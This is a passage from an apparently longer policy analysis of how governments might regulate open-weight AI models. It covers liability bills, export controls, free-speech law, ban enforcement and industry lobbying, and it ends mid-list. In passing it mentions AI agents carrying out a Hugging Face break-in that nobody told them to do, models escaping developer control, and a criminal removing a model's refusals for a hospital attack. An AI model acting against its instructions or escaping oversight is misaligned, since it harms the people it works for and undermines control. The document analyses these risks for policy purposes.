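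Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His objections, which did not concern open weights, were that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones could be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. California's next attempt, SB 53, became law without settling who answers for modified copies. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the bill lost liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Open-source developers have since won changes to other Californian bills. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, explains that such bills often assume that a single company develops a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards.

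### The SAFE AI Act

Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy are drafting a federal law in Congress called the SAFE AI Act. They published an outline on 19 November 2026 and, according to Targeted News Service, released a discussion draft on 2 December. Critics say the bill would require federal permission to publish a model and would make developers liable for versions that other people fine-tune later.

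The first criticism fits a rival Senate bill better. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that the MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. (A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set no binding federal standards.)

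A licence requirement and a power to block differ most when officials are slow. A developer that needs a licence has to wait for approval, while one that faces only a power to block can release its model unless officials stop it. Compulsory testing before release could remove much of that difference, since the developer might have to wait for the evaluators to finish. Officials would have reason to be stricter with open releases, because they couldn't reverse a mistaken clearance.

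The second criticism is harder to judge. Hashim and colleagues describe a rule that would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Whether this covers fine-tuned versions depends on whether an altered copy still counts as the developer's model, and on whose intentions matter. The rule is most obviously aimed at incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which nobody had told the agents to carry out. In the hospital case, the model did what the criminal wanted. If "unintended" refers to the user's intentions, the developer would not be liable for that attack. If it refers to the developer's, almost any misuse of an altered copy could qualify, and the critics would have a strong case. Legislators could remove the doubt by defining whose intentions count and when a model modified by someone else is still the developer's.

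In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Jacobs describes the power to halt models as "targeted emergency authority" for those that pose a serious and immediate danger. Her description partly answers the complaint about permission, although an emergency power is narrower than a power to block any release that fails a safety standard. Maloy wants companies to show that they have "done their homework" before their systems are widely used, and Beyer invites further comments on the text. None of the three sponsors mentions open weights or fine-tuned copies.

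Much would also depend on what officials consider unacceptable danger. The dri.es essay suggests that a government should block a release only if it has clear evidence that the model would make mass-casualty or similar harm much easier than existing models and tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, the essay's author had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, but expected one to eventually.

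Much of the bill might also take effect too late. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. If open models keep improving at their recent pace, they will match today's best closed models well before then.

### The strict liability model bill

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is much more explicit about modified models. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, wrote it for state legislatures to adopt. It applies only to developers that have used more than 10^26 FLOP in a training run, and only when a model causes a catastrophe, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage over 12 months. A developer that publishes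 weights is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model, or of any model derived from it, for five years after release.

The hospital attack would probably count as a disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer would then owe the full $1.2 billion. If another frontier developer had also contributed to the model, the victims could claim the full amount from either company, and the one that paid could recover a share from the other. The bill exempts the hobbyist and the hosting site, though victims could still sue them under other laws.

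The main justification in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is that victims can't prove negligence when only a few laboratories have the evidence. This is less true of open-weight models, since a victim's experts can download the model and test it. But they still can't see how the developer trained it, what the developer's own tests showed, or what its staff knew before release.

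The institute presents its bill as the usual rule for very dangerous activities, but the open-weight clause goes further than that rule normally does by making a developer answer for what strangers do with a model it no longer controls. In other respects the clause is milder than the rest of the bill. It has a five-year limit and requires foreseeability, while the bill's general rule for frontier developers does neither. However, the general rule also covers developers whose published weights enabled the harm, so a court would have to decide whether victims could use it to get around those limits. The open-weight clause applies to "high-capability" models, a term the bill never defines.

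The bill could also expose closed developers to claims, because its chain of responsibility includes the developer of any model from which another was distilled. For example, an American company whose chatbot a rival had copied without permission could face a claim over the copy, unless a court found the company's contribution too remote to be a cause.

### Whether strict liability amounts to a ban

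The institute's bill does not ban anything or require a developer to get permission before publishing a model. The developer pays only if a catastrophe follows, so the bill's practical effect depends on how much the developer gains from publishing compared with what it might have to pay.

Suppose that publishing a model earns a developer $5 million in reputation and paid services, while other people gain $100 million from using it. Suppose also that the release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a $10 billion catastrophe within five years. The expected harm is 0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million, far less than the total benefit of $105 million, so the release is worthwhile for society. But a developer strictly liable for that harm would compare the $10 million with its own $5 million and keep the weights private. A closed developer has less of this problem because it can charge its users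 for the risk. Strict liability could therefore prevent some open releases that would do more good than harm, and for those releases the claim that it amounts to a ban is partly right.

Strict liability can also fail to prevent a release that it should prevent. Suppose the chance of the same catastrophe is 1 in 20, which raises the expected harm to $500 million. A start-up with $50 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only 0.05 × $50 million = $2.5 million, and it still gains by publishing. The rule deters a wealthy company much more than a poor one or a foreign one whose assets American courts can't reach.

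Compulsory insurance would make the start-up take more of the risk into account, because an insurer would want to see safety tests before covering it. But insurers set prices from past losses, and they have no record of AI catastrophes. If they refused to cover open releases, compulsory insurance would in effect ban those releases. The institute's bill neither requires insurance nor caps damages.

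Operators of American nuclear plants must buy private insurance and share larger losses through a common fund, and the law caps their total liability for an accident at roughly $16 billion. A cap makes a loss easier to insure, but leaves victims or taxpayers to bear anything above it. Insurers can inspect a nuclear plant every year and demand repairs, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can't repair the copies it has released.

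The institute's open-weight clause limits liability to foreseeable harm, but this may protect developers less than it appears to. If liability requires only that a developer could foresee someone removing a model's refusals and using it for hacking, nearly every frontier release meets that standard. If the developer must have been able to foresee that this particular model could help with an attack on this scale, liability would depend heavily on test results. A company might then be tempted to test less, although "reasonably foreseeable" normally includes whatever a competent test would have found.

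A safe harbour, such as the one that the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes for open weights, would protect developers from liability if they met set conditions. These could include testing altered versions and giving defenders early access. Developers would know before release what the law expected of them, and a small company could comply without insuring against a $10 billion loss. But developers would have little reason to do more than the conditions required, even after new research had shown them to be inadequate. In the hospital case, a developer that had met all the conditions would owe nothing, and the victims could sue only the hobbyist, the hosting site and a criminal they might never find.

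## Whether governments can restrict published weights

Liability rules leave the decision to publish with the developer. A government could instead ban people from publishing, hosting or using a particular model, but it would need the legal power to do so and a way to enforce the ban. A court might strike down a ban that would have worked, or uphold one that hardly anyone obeys.

### Why US export rules stop at publication

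The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, cover software and technical information as well as goods. A company that sends a closed model's weights to a customer in Brazil is exporting them. Giving them to a Brazilian visitor in Texas is a "deemed export", which the rules treat in much the same way.

But the regulations exempt software and information that anyone can obtain and freely pass on, regardless of how dangerous they are. An ordinary open-weight release fits that description. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this exemption, like a similar one in sanctions law, reflects the First Amendment's protection of access to information.

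The exemption is Commerce's own regulation, and the department has already narrowed it to exclude files that are ready to make a gun on a 3D printer, even when they are on a public website. Commerce could try to write a similar exception for weights with certain capabilities. Its authority would still mainly cover copies in the United States and American models abroad, so it probably couldn't restrict a Chinese model on a Chinese server.

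Export controls are also an odd way to keep out a foreign model. When American officials suggested using them against Chinese models in July 2026, Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* called the idea puzzling, because a US company that downloads Kimi K3 is importing it.

The Commerce Department has a separate programme for risky foreign information technology. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* suggests using it to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models, and cites the department's 2024 ban on the Russian antivirus program Kaspersky as a precedent. But the programme rests on an emergency-powers law that forbids the president to regulate "informational materials", which might well include weights. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that prohibition to block restrictions on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok.

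Congress avoided the problem in 2024 by passing a statute about TikTok. The Supreme Court upheld the statute because the app collected Americans' data. That reasoning applies poorly to an open-weight model, since a copy on American machines can run without sending any data to China.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States once wrote an export rule for weights. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS announced what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Besides limiting chip exports, it created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers would need a licence to send such weights to any country. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that BIS would normally grant licences for close allies and refuse them for all other countries.

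Open-weight models were exempt because published information falls outside the regulations. Most models derived from them were also exempt. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes a further exemption for closed models weaker than the best open ones. If a developer had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a rival's weaker closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer have needed a licence. No release had yet had this effect, since even Llama 3.1 405B was trained with well under 10^26 FLOP.

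The rule protected secret weights, so it exempted published ones. A company would have needed a licence to store its weights in a guarded data centre in India, but not to publish them for everyone in India and China. This looks perverse at first, but in practice few companies would give away a model worth billions to avoid applying for a licence.

According to BIS, companies had 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* quotes the Commerce Department's explanation that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reports that in August the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also came out against export controls on open-weight models.

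When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it had no classification for weights to rely on. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers it used: one to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and one to tell a particular company that it needs a licence. As the Harvard Law Review essay points out, the second power comes from a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, yet the order applied to foreigners of every nationality. A lawsuit filed on 23 June argues that using a hosted model is not an export, because the customer sends a question and gets an answer but never sees the weights.

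That objection would not help a developer that wanted to publish its weights, because people who download a model receive the technology itself. Commerce could therefore send a similar letter to an American company shortly before a release. The company would reply that publication is exempt. No court has decided whether officials can use a licence requirement to stop weights from becoming public. Cremean (2026), in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, expects courts to uphold export decisions by federal agencies, though a free-speech claim would make that less certain.

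### What controls can reach after publication

For export controls to help after a release, as Khawam thinks they can, they must apply to things that a developer doesn't give away with the weights, above all computing power. K3's file is 1.56 terabytes, and a common type of AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model takes

1,560 ÷ 80 = 19.5, or at least 20 chips

with more needed for the work itself. A government that controls the supply of chips can make a model of this size harder to run on a large scale.

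Chip controls hinder foreign laboratories more than criminals. Training a successor to K3 takes thousands of chips for months, while a gang might need 20 for a weekend. At a hypothetical price of $3 per chip-hour, 48 hours would cost the gang $2,880. In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended its controls to chips that companies use remotely, under what CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls the Remote Access Rule. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, explains that data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies now need licences for advanced chips. This may delay the next Chinese model, but models already published remain available.

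People also evade export controls on chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes a fast-growing grey market and warns that people will get around any single point of control. It recommends several layers of control, including limits on access to the computing used to run models. Still, customs officers can seize chips, and smugglers must then buy replacements. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) observes that controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods.

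### The encryption cases

American officials have tried to license the publication of software before. In the 1990s export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled two to one in his favour.

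The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to express ideas precisely. It therefore treated the licensing system as a prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before publication. The panel held that the system was unlawful because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and provided no adequate court review. The ruling covered only source code. The full court withdrew the panel's decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. *Bernstein* is therefore influential but not binding.

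Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. Officials let him export a printed book chapter containing the code but required a licence for the same code in electronic form. In 2000 another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that the government may regulate code because of what it makes a computer do. The court sent the case back to a lower court because the export rules had since changed.

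### Whether weights are speech

Weights resemble source code in that people share them, researchers study them, and computers use them to perform tasks. The main difference is that nobody can read them. In the 1990s, supporters of the encryption program PGP avoided the export rules by printing its source code as a book, which people abroad scanned back into computers. At 3,000 characters a page, K3's weights would fill about 500 million pages, and a reader would learn almost nothing from them.

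In a 2024 article for the legal website Lawfare, Alan Rozenshtein concludes that the encryption cases don't protect weights, because weights serve only as instructions for a machine. If courts agreed, the government would need little more than a rational reason for a restriction.

The First Amendment protects films, even though nobody can read the data on a film disc either. Model weights are different, because a disc contains a particular work that somebody made, while a model can produce almost any text and its weights express no particular message. According to a rival essay in Lawfare, however, language models are themselves "pure speech" because they are made from human expression and imitate it. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. The essay accepts that some regulation would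 survive even this test.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position, treating general models as tools that people use to express themselves or for purposes unrelated to expression, such as designing proteins. The Constitution gives such tools some protection. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink. On this view, courts would strike down a law against models that criticise the government but might uphold one against models that help people make nerve agents.

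The middle position is probably the most convincing, because it doesn't require the weights themselves to express a message and still takes account of how much people write with these models. It also fits a 2001 federal appeals court decision about DeCSS, a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

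TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) goes further and argues that everything a chatbot writes is protected. Even if this is right, restricting one set of weights leaves people free to say anything the model would have said, so the argument about outputs doesn't settle whether governments can restrict weights.

A government's reasons for a ban may matter more than how courts classify weights. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes that the Commerce Department measure both a model's security flaws and its ideological alignment with a foreign adversary, and restrict models partly on the results. Courts are most hostile to laws that target ideas, as a ban based on what a model says about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square would, whereas a ban based on security flaws would target function. The fact that a developer is foreign would not help the government much. In 1965 the Supreme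 Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda addressed to them, because the law interfered with the recipients' rights.

### Safeguards for a licensing system

The civil-liberties group CDT (2024) told the US government that it might have to tailor rules on open models to the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system for weights, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible advice for a legislature, because a court that decided weights are speech could otherwise strike down the whole system.

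Case law indicates what those protections would be. When the Supreme Court rejected Maryland's film licensing system in 1965, it required officials to either grant a licence or go to court within a short, fixed time. The government must then prove its case, and the court must rule promptly. *Bernstein* also requires clear limits on officials' discretion.

A law restricting the release of weights could meet these conditions by setting a public threshold for dangerous capability and giving the government a fixed period, such as 30 days, to test a model. If the tests showed that the model exceeded the threshold, officials would have to persuade a judge to block the release. If officials missed the deadline, the developer could release the model.

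Secrecy would be the main difficulty. The hacking tests under President Trump's executive order of June 2026 are classified, and there are good reasons to keep a detailed test for biological weapons secret. But a developer can't plan around a threshold it doesn't know or easily dispute evidence it hasn't seen. Judges with security clearance could review such evidence in private, as they do in some other national security cases. The Fable letter would not have met most of these conditions, because Commerce sent it without warning, set no deadline for a decision and did not go before a judge.

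### A ban on one model after release

Suppose that Congress bans a named open-weight model of K3's size three months after its release, and that the courts uphold the law. Copies are already on servers around the world. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, making another takes about three and a half hours:

(1.56 × 10^12 bytes × 8) ÷ 10^9 bits per second ≈ 12,500 seconds

| Step | Effect on ordinary businesses | Effect on determined criminals |
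|---|---|---|
| Hosting sites delete the files | Most new users choose another model | A few hours' delay |
| Cloud providers stop offering it | Most existing customers switch | They rent machines and load their own copy |
| Companies must stop using it | Most comply once they find it | None |
| Possessing it becomes a crime | They delete stored copies | One more charge if police catch them |
| Foreign sites come under pressure | Little further effect | A longer search for a copy |

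Hosting sites could find exact copies by comparing digital fingerprints of the files. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so a fine-tuned version under another name would get past this check. The sites could look for similar weights instead, which takes far more computing, or act on tips. Even imperfect enforcement can affect businesses, because few companies want to build a product on a file that is hard to find.

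Cloud providers that sell ready-made access to models know which ones they are running. In K3's case, the largest of them would also be easy to find, because Moonshot's licence requires them to sign a separate agreement. A provider that only rents out machines usually can't see which model a customer has loaded. Identity checks would discourage some customers, but not those using a front company, a stolen account or a provider abroad.

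The ban on corporate use would depend on companies knowing which models they run. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already in wide use across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. The committee compares the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which took years and billions of dollars to remove. Deleting a model file is much cheaper than replacing a phone mast, but the model can be hard to find because a company may use it only through a supplier's product. The coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf, for example, have integrated models from Z.AI.

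The ban on Kaspersky cut off the constant updates that antivirus software needs, so people who kept it were left with a product that got worse every week. A ban on published weights would lack this advantage, because downloaded weights work just as well years later, though newer models will surpass them.

Officials could find private copies of the weights mainly when searching a computer for some other reason. A possession offence would deter hobbyists and researchers with something to lose. But someone planning to extort millions from a hospital already risks many years in prison and is unlikely to worry about a further charge for possessing the weights.

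Alibaba runs a large hosting site for models in China, and the United States could not enforce an order to delete a Chinese model from it without the Chinese government's help. Even if the biggest foreign sites cooperated, people could share the model's files directly with one another.

Commentators disagree about whether such a ban would be worthwhile. Uko (2026) reports in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make an American ban nearly impossible to enforce. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, expects a ban to stop only legitimate companies and researchers. MacCarthy answers that people say the same about gun control, and that hosting sites and cloud companies are subject to US law. A ban would drive dangerous models underground, alongside stolen credit cards and other goods that ordinary people avoid.

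The comparison with guns makes the ban look more effective than it would be, because model weights, unlike guns, can be copied quickly and for free. Laws against child abuse images, another of MacCarthy's examples, are a closer comparison. They keep the material off ordinary websites and allow police to prosecute those who have it, but they haven't eliminated it. Similarly, the court in the DeCSS case issued its order despite the magazine's objection that the program it had posted was already all over the internet, and the program remained easy to find.

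How much a ban achieves depends on who would do the harm. A ban could work well against a model that writes insecure code for the businesses that rely on it, because it would reach those businesses. It would mostly fail to stop a ransomware gang or a group trying to make a pathogen, and it would also take the model away from defenders such as Hugging Face. Many offenders fall between these groups. For example, a teenager who makes fake sexual images with an easily available program may not bother if finding it takes a week.

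### A rule before first publication

Before release, one company has the weights. If a government forbids publication and the company obeys, there are no public copies, and a criminal would have to steal the model or find a way to misuse the developer's hosted version. None of the five steps above could achieve this after release.

Such an order is also a prior restraint, the kind of order American courts are least willing to allow. In 1979 the government asked a federal judge to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The judge agreed, citing the possibility of nuclear war. Six months later a Wisconsin newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped the case. A court may thus accept a prior restraint when the danger is grave enough, but the restraint serves a purpose only until someone else publishes the same information.

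If the United States restricts the publication of model weights, developers elsewhere will probably still publish theirs. MacCarthy considers jurisdiction the real weakness of any American restriction, and the problem affects rules that apply before publication as much as bans imposed afterwards. The United States can't forbid Moonshot to upload weights in Beijing. It could make safety tests a condition of selling access in the American market, as MacCarthy proposes, but a developer that cared more about its reputation or customers elsewhere could publish anyway.

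China's government could stop Moonshot from publishing weights and may eventually want to. It already screens models, mainly for political content, before developers offer them to the Chinese public. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese models. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) links this to concern about the models' hacking abilities. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that President Xi Jinping endorsed open source that month and, in the same speech, called for AI to be secure and controllable. In Webster's view, the government had not yet decided how to balance the two. Any new controls had not stopped the strongest Chinese releases by November, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro.

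Until China also restricts publication, an American rule would keep little from criminals, because the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is less capable than Moonshot's. The rule would matter much more if an American company decided to publish a model as strong as the best closed ones. No foreign open-weight model would match it, so the rule would delay criminals' access by the months a Chinese developer needed to catch up.

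## Who lobbies on open-weight rules and what they gain

A rule on publishing weights would also move customers and money between companies, which is why so many of them lobby over it. Congress took an interest before most of that lobbying began. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and within days someone had posted the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. On 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risk (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, 2023).

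The senators wrote that open access helps outsiders find and fix weaknesses, and warned that centralising AI could entrench the largest technology companies. But they thought Meta should have expected the leak, and saw little sign that it had considered the consequences. When asked to write a note pretending to be someone's son who needed money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote it. The senators gave Meta nine days to answer their questions, including whether it had considered offering LLaMA only through an API and whether it had guidelines on when a model should not be public.

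Three weeks earlier, as VentureBeat noted, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had told the same subcommittee that he agreed with calls for a new AI regulator. Adam Thierer, quoted in R Street Institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, said officials find open source harder to control and some sellers of closed software would rather see it go away. The letter had little visible effect on Meta, which released LLaMA's successor for commercial use six weeks later.

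### Why open release attracts lobbyists

An open-weight model limits what closed developers can charge. For a customer who could run the open model instead,

highest price for the closed model = cost of running the open model + value of the closed model's extra quality

If a job costs $2 with the open model and the closed model's better work is worth another $3 to the customer, the closed developer can charge up to $5. A new open release that halves the difference in quality lowers that maximum to $3.50, even for customers who never switch.

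Companies that sell the chips and computing needed to run models benefit from the same fall in price. Nvidia sells more chips when more people use AI, whoever trained the models. A cloud provider can rent out machines to run a model it spent nothing to develop.

Open release also leaves governments with no single company to negotiate with. When officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, it did. No company can agree to limits on behalf of everyone who hosts or modifies an open model, so officials need a general rule, which gives everyone it would affect a reason to lobby.

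| Group | What it asks for | What it gains | Where its position runs against its interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI | Anthropic wants compulsory tests, chip controls and action against distillation; OpenAI opposes restrictions on open weights | Less competition, if rules slow open models down | Tests would bind Anthropic too; OpenAI defends its competitors' right to publish |
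| Open developers, such as Meta and Z.AI | No early restrictions on open models | More users, and customers for paid services | Z.AI helped write a framework with a lower risk threshold for open models |
| Chip and cloud firms, such as Nvidia and Amazon | No early restrictions; more computing for start-ups and researchers | Sales, whichever model customers choose | Amazon owns part of Anthropic, which open models compete with |
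| Start-ups and their investors, such as Y Combinator | No broad ban on Chinese models | Cheap models to build on | They accept targeted safeguards, which could raise their costs |
| Safety groups, such as Encode and the Future of Life Institute | Binding rules, or liability for catastrophes | Influence and donations, which depend on public concern | They attack Anthropic, the large developer closest to their views |
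| Academics | Access to weights and computing | Material for research | Some who need open weights publish evidence of how easily people misuse them |

A company's interests can change. In 2024 Zuckerberg defended open release partly by arguing that selling access to models was not Meta's business. But in April 2026, according to *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Meta introduced Muse Spark through its own applications and an API without publishing the weights. Meta still opposes restrictions, perhaps because it wants to keep the option of releasing models either way.

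### The July 2026 letters

The dispute intensified after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and reports suggested that the Trump administration might restrict Chinese open-weight models. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* says the measures reportedly under discussion were trade blocklists, security warnings and possibly an executive order aimed at open models. A White House official called one report of a ban "baseless speculation".

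Nearly 200 American start-ups asked President Trump and two senior officials not to cut off access to the Chinese models. A new group, the Little Tech Association, sent the letters, and the signatories included the start-up investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. According to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*, founders short of cash use these models to avoid paying Anthropic or OpenAI. Suhail Doshi, a start-up founder, called a ban "great for Anthropic" and predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die". He was probably exaggerating, since many could switch to a weaker American open-weight model or pay more for a closed one. The association's director, Harry Godfrey, accepted that there were real security concerns and asked for targeted rather than sweeping measures.

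Larger companies published their own letter on 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X. It had about 25 signatories, including Meta, Palantir, IBM and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, but not OpenAI or Anthropic (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told Fortune (2026) the day before that he did not support a ban on Chinese models. OpenAI and Google signed that weekend, and Amazon also joined. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

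Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including the White House AI adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety to defend its business. Amodei replied in a post for Anthropic on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He wrote that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good".

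Amodei most fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for military dominance or repression. Such a government could keep its models secret, so American businesses' use of Chinese open weights has little effect on this risk. He also fears misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and models that act against their users' intentions. He thinks open weights may carry more of this second risk, but that a ban on business use would not reduce it, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American companies. He acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but denies that this is his aim.

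### Where the signatories and Amodei disagree

| Question | The letter's signatories | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Do open weights widen access and competition? | Yes, many organisations can build on them, which pushes prices down | Yes, at least for some uses |
| Do they give customers more control? | Yes, customers avoid dependence on one supplier | Yes |
| Should governments ban them? | No | No |
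| Do they make safeguards easier to develop? | Yes, more people can examine models and fix weaknesses | Not necessarily |
| Do they help defenders more than attackers? | Defenders need models as capable as the attackers' | The opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology |
| When should protections apply? | When they address "real and demonstrated harms" | Before release, through compulsory tests of all sufficiently capable models |
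| What about distillation? | A legitimate technique; targeted legal remedies for unlawful copying | A crackdown on distillation on an industrial scale |
| What about chips? | More computing for start-ups and researchers | No powerful chips for China, and action against smuggling |

The two sides agree on more than their public quarrel suggested. Both oppose a ban, and the signatories concede that nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions of a model. They disagree mainly about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. If protections require demonstrated harm, an open developer can keep publishing until somebody shows that a release has caused damage, and by then nobody can recall that release. Amodei's tests would come early enough, but he doesn't define "sufficiently capable" in his post or say what result should stop a release.

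On safeguards, the signatories compare open models with open-source software, which many people inspect and repair. The comparison is partly right, since EleutherAI, a signatory, led the most successful published work on durable safeguards. But someone who wants to misuse a model can ignore a safer version, and nobody can read weights the way programmers read source code.

The evidence on attack and defence is mixed. Hugging Face's use of an open model during the July break-in supports the signatories on cybersecurity. Amodei is more persuasive on biology, where vaccines take far longer than software fixes, though he presents the attackers' advantage there as an unproven concern that tests should settle.

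Distillation divides companies partly because those with the best models have the most to lose from copying. In *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya finds complaints about distillation hard to understand from an industry that has been sued for training on allegedly pirated books. It thinks breach of contract would usually be the strongest legal claim against distillation, though a developer's terms of service do not bind people who never agreed to them.

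### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported on a leaked confidential draft of a federal safety bill that Anthropic was proposing to members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine and said it reflected a policy framework the company had promoted since June.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine AI companies and their frontier models. The companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according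 to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Safety advocates had expected more from Anthropic. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, collects their main objections to the draft bill. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or for safe models. To block a model, it would have to ask a federal court, which would have to consider the harm that blocking it might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the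 model available.

The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, such as California's SB 53, and prevented state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, argued that a federal law that displaces state rules should at least be able to adapt. Hashim nevertheless praised the draft's provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and AI systems that automate AI research.

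The requirement to go to court is easier to defend than the critics suggest, because if weights count as speech, a judge would have to review a ban on publishing them anyway. But the draft's one-sided list of harms and its lack of power to improve the standards are both faults.

The draft also works better for closed models than for open ones. A court order could take a hosted model offline even after a long hearing, but it would come too late if a developer published the weights while the judge was still considering the case. The word "imminent" is also an obstacle, because an attacker might not use a published model until months after its release.

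Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework as legislation and that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that by circulating a bill, a company shows what it is asking for, and that this bill was unacceptable even as a compromise. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised revisions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Amodei said on 7 December that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task.

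### The regulatory capture argument

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage at the public's expense. Bolt (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Push Has a Second Target*, an article for the conservative site Townhall, accuses large AI companies of promoting federal rules to limit open-source models. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Open-weight models take business from closed developers.
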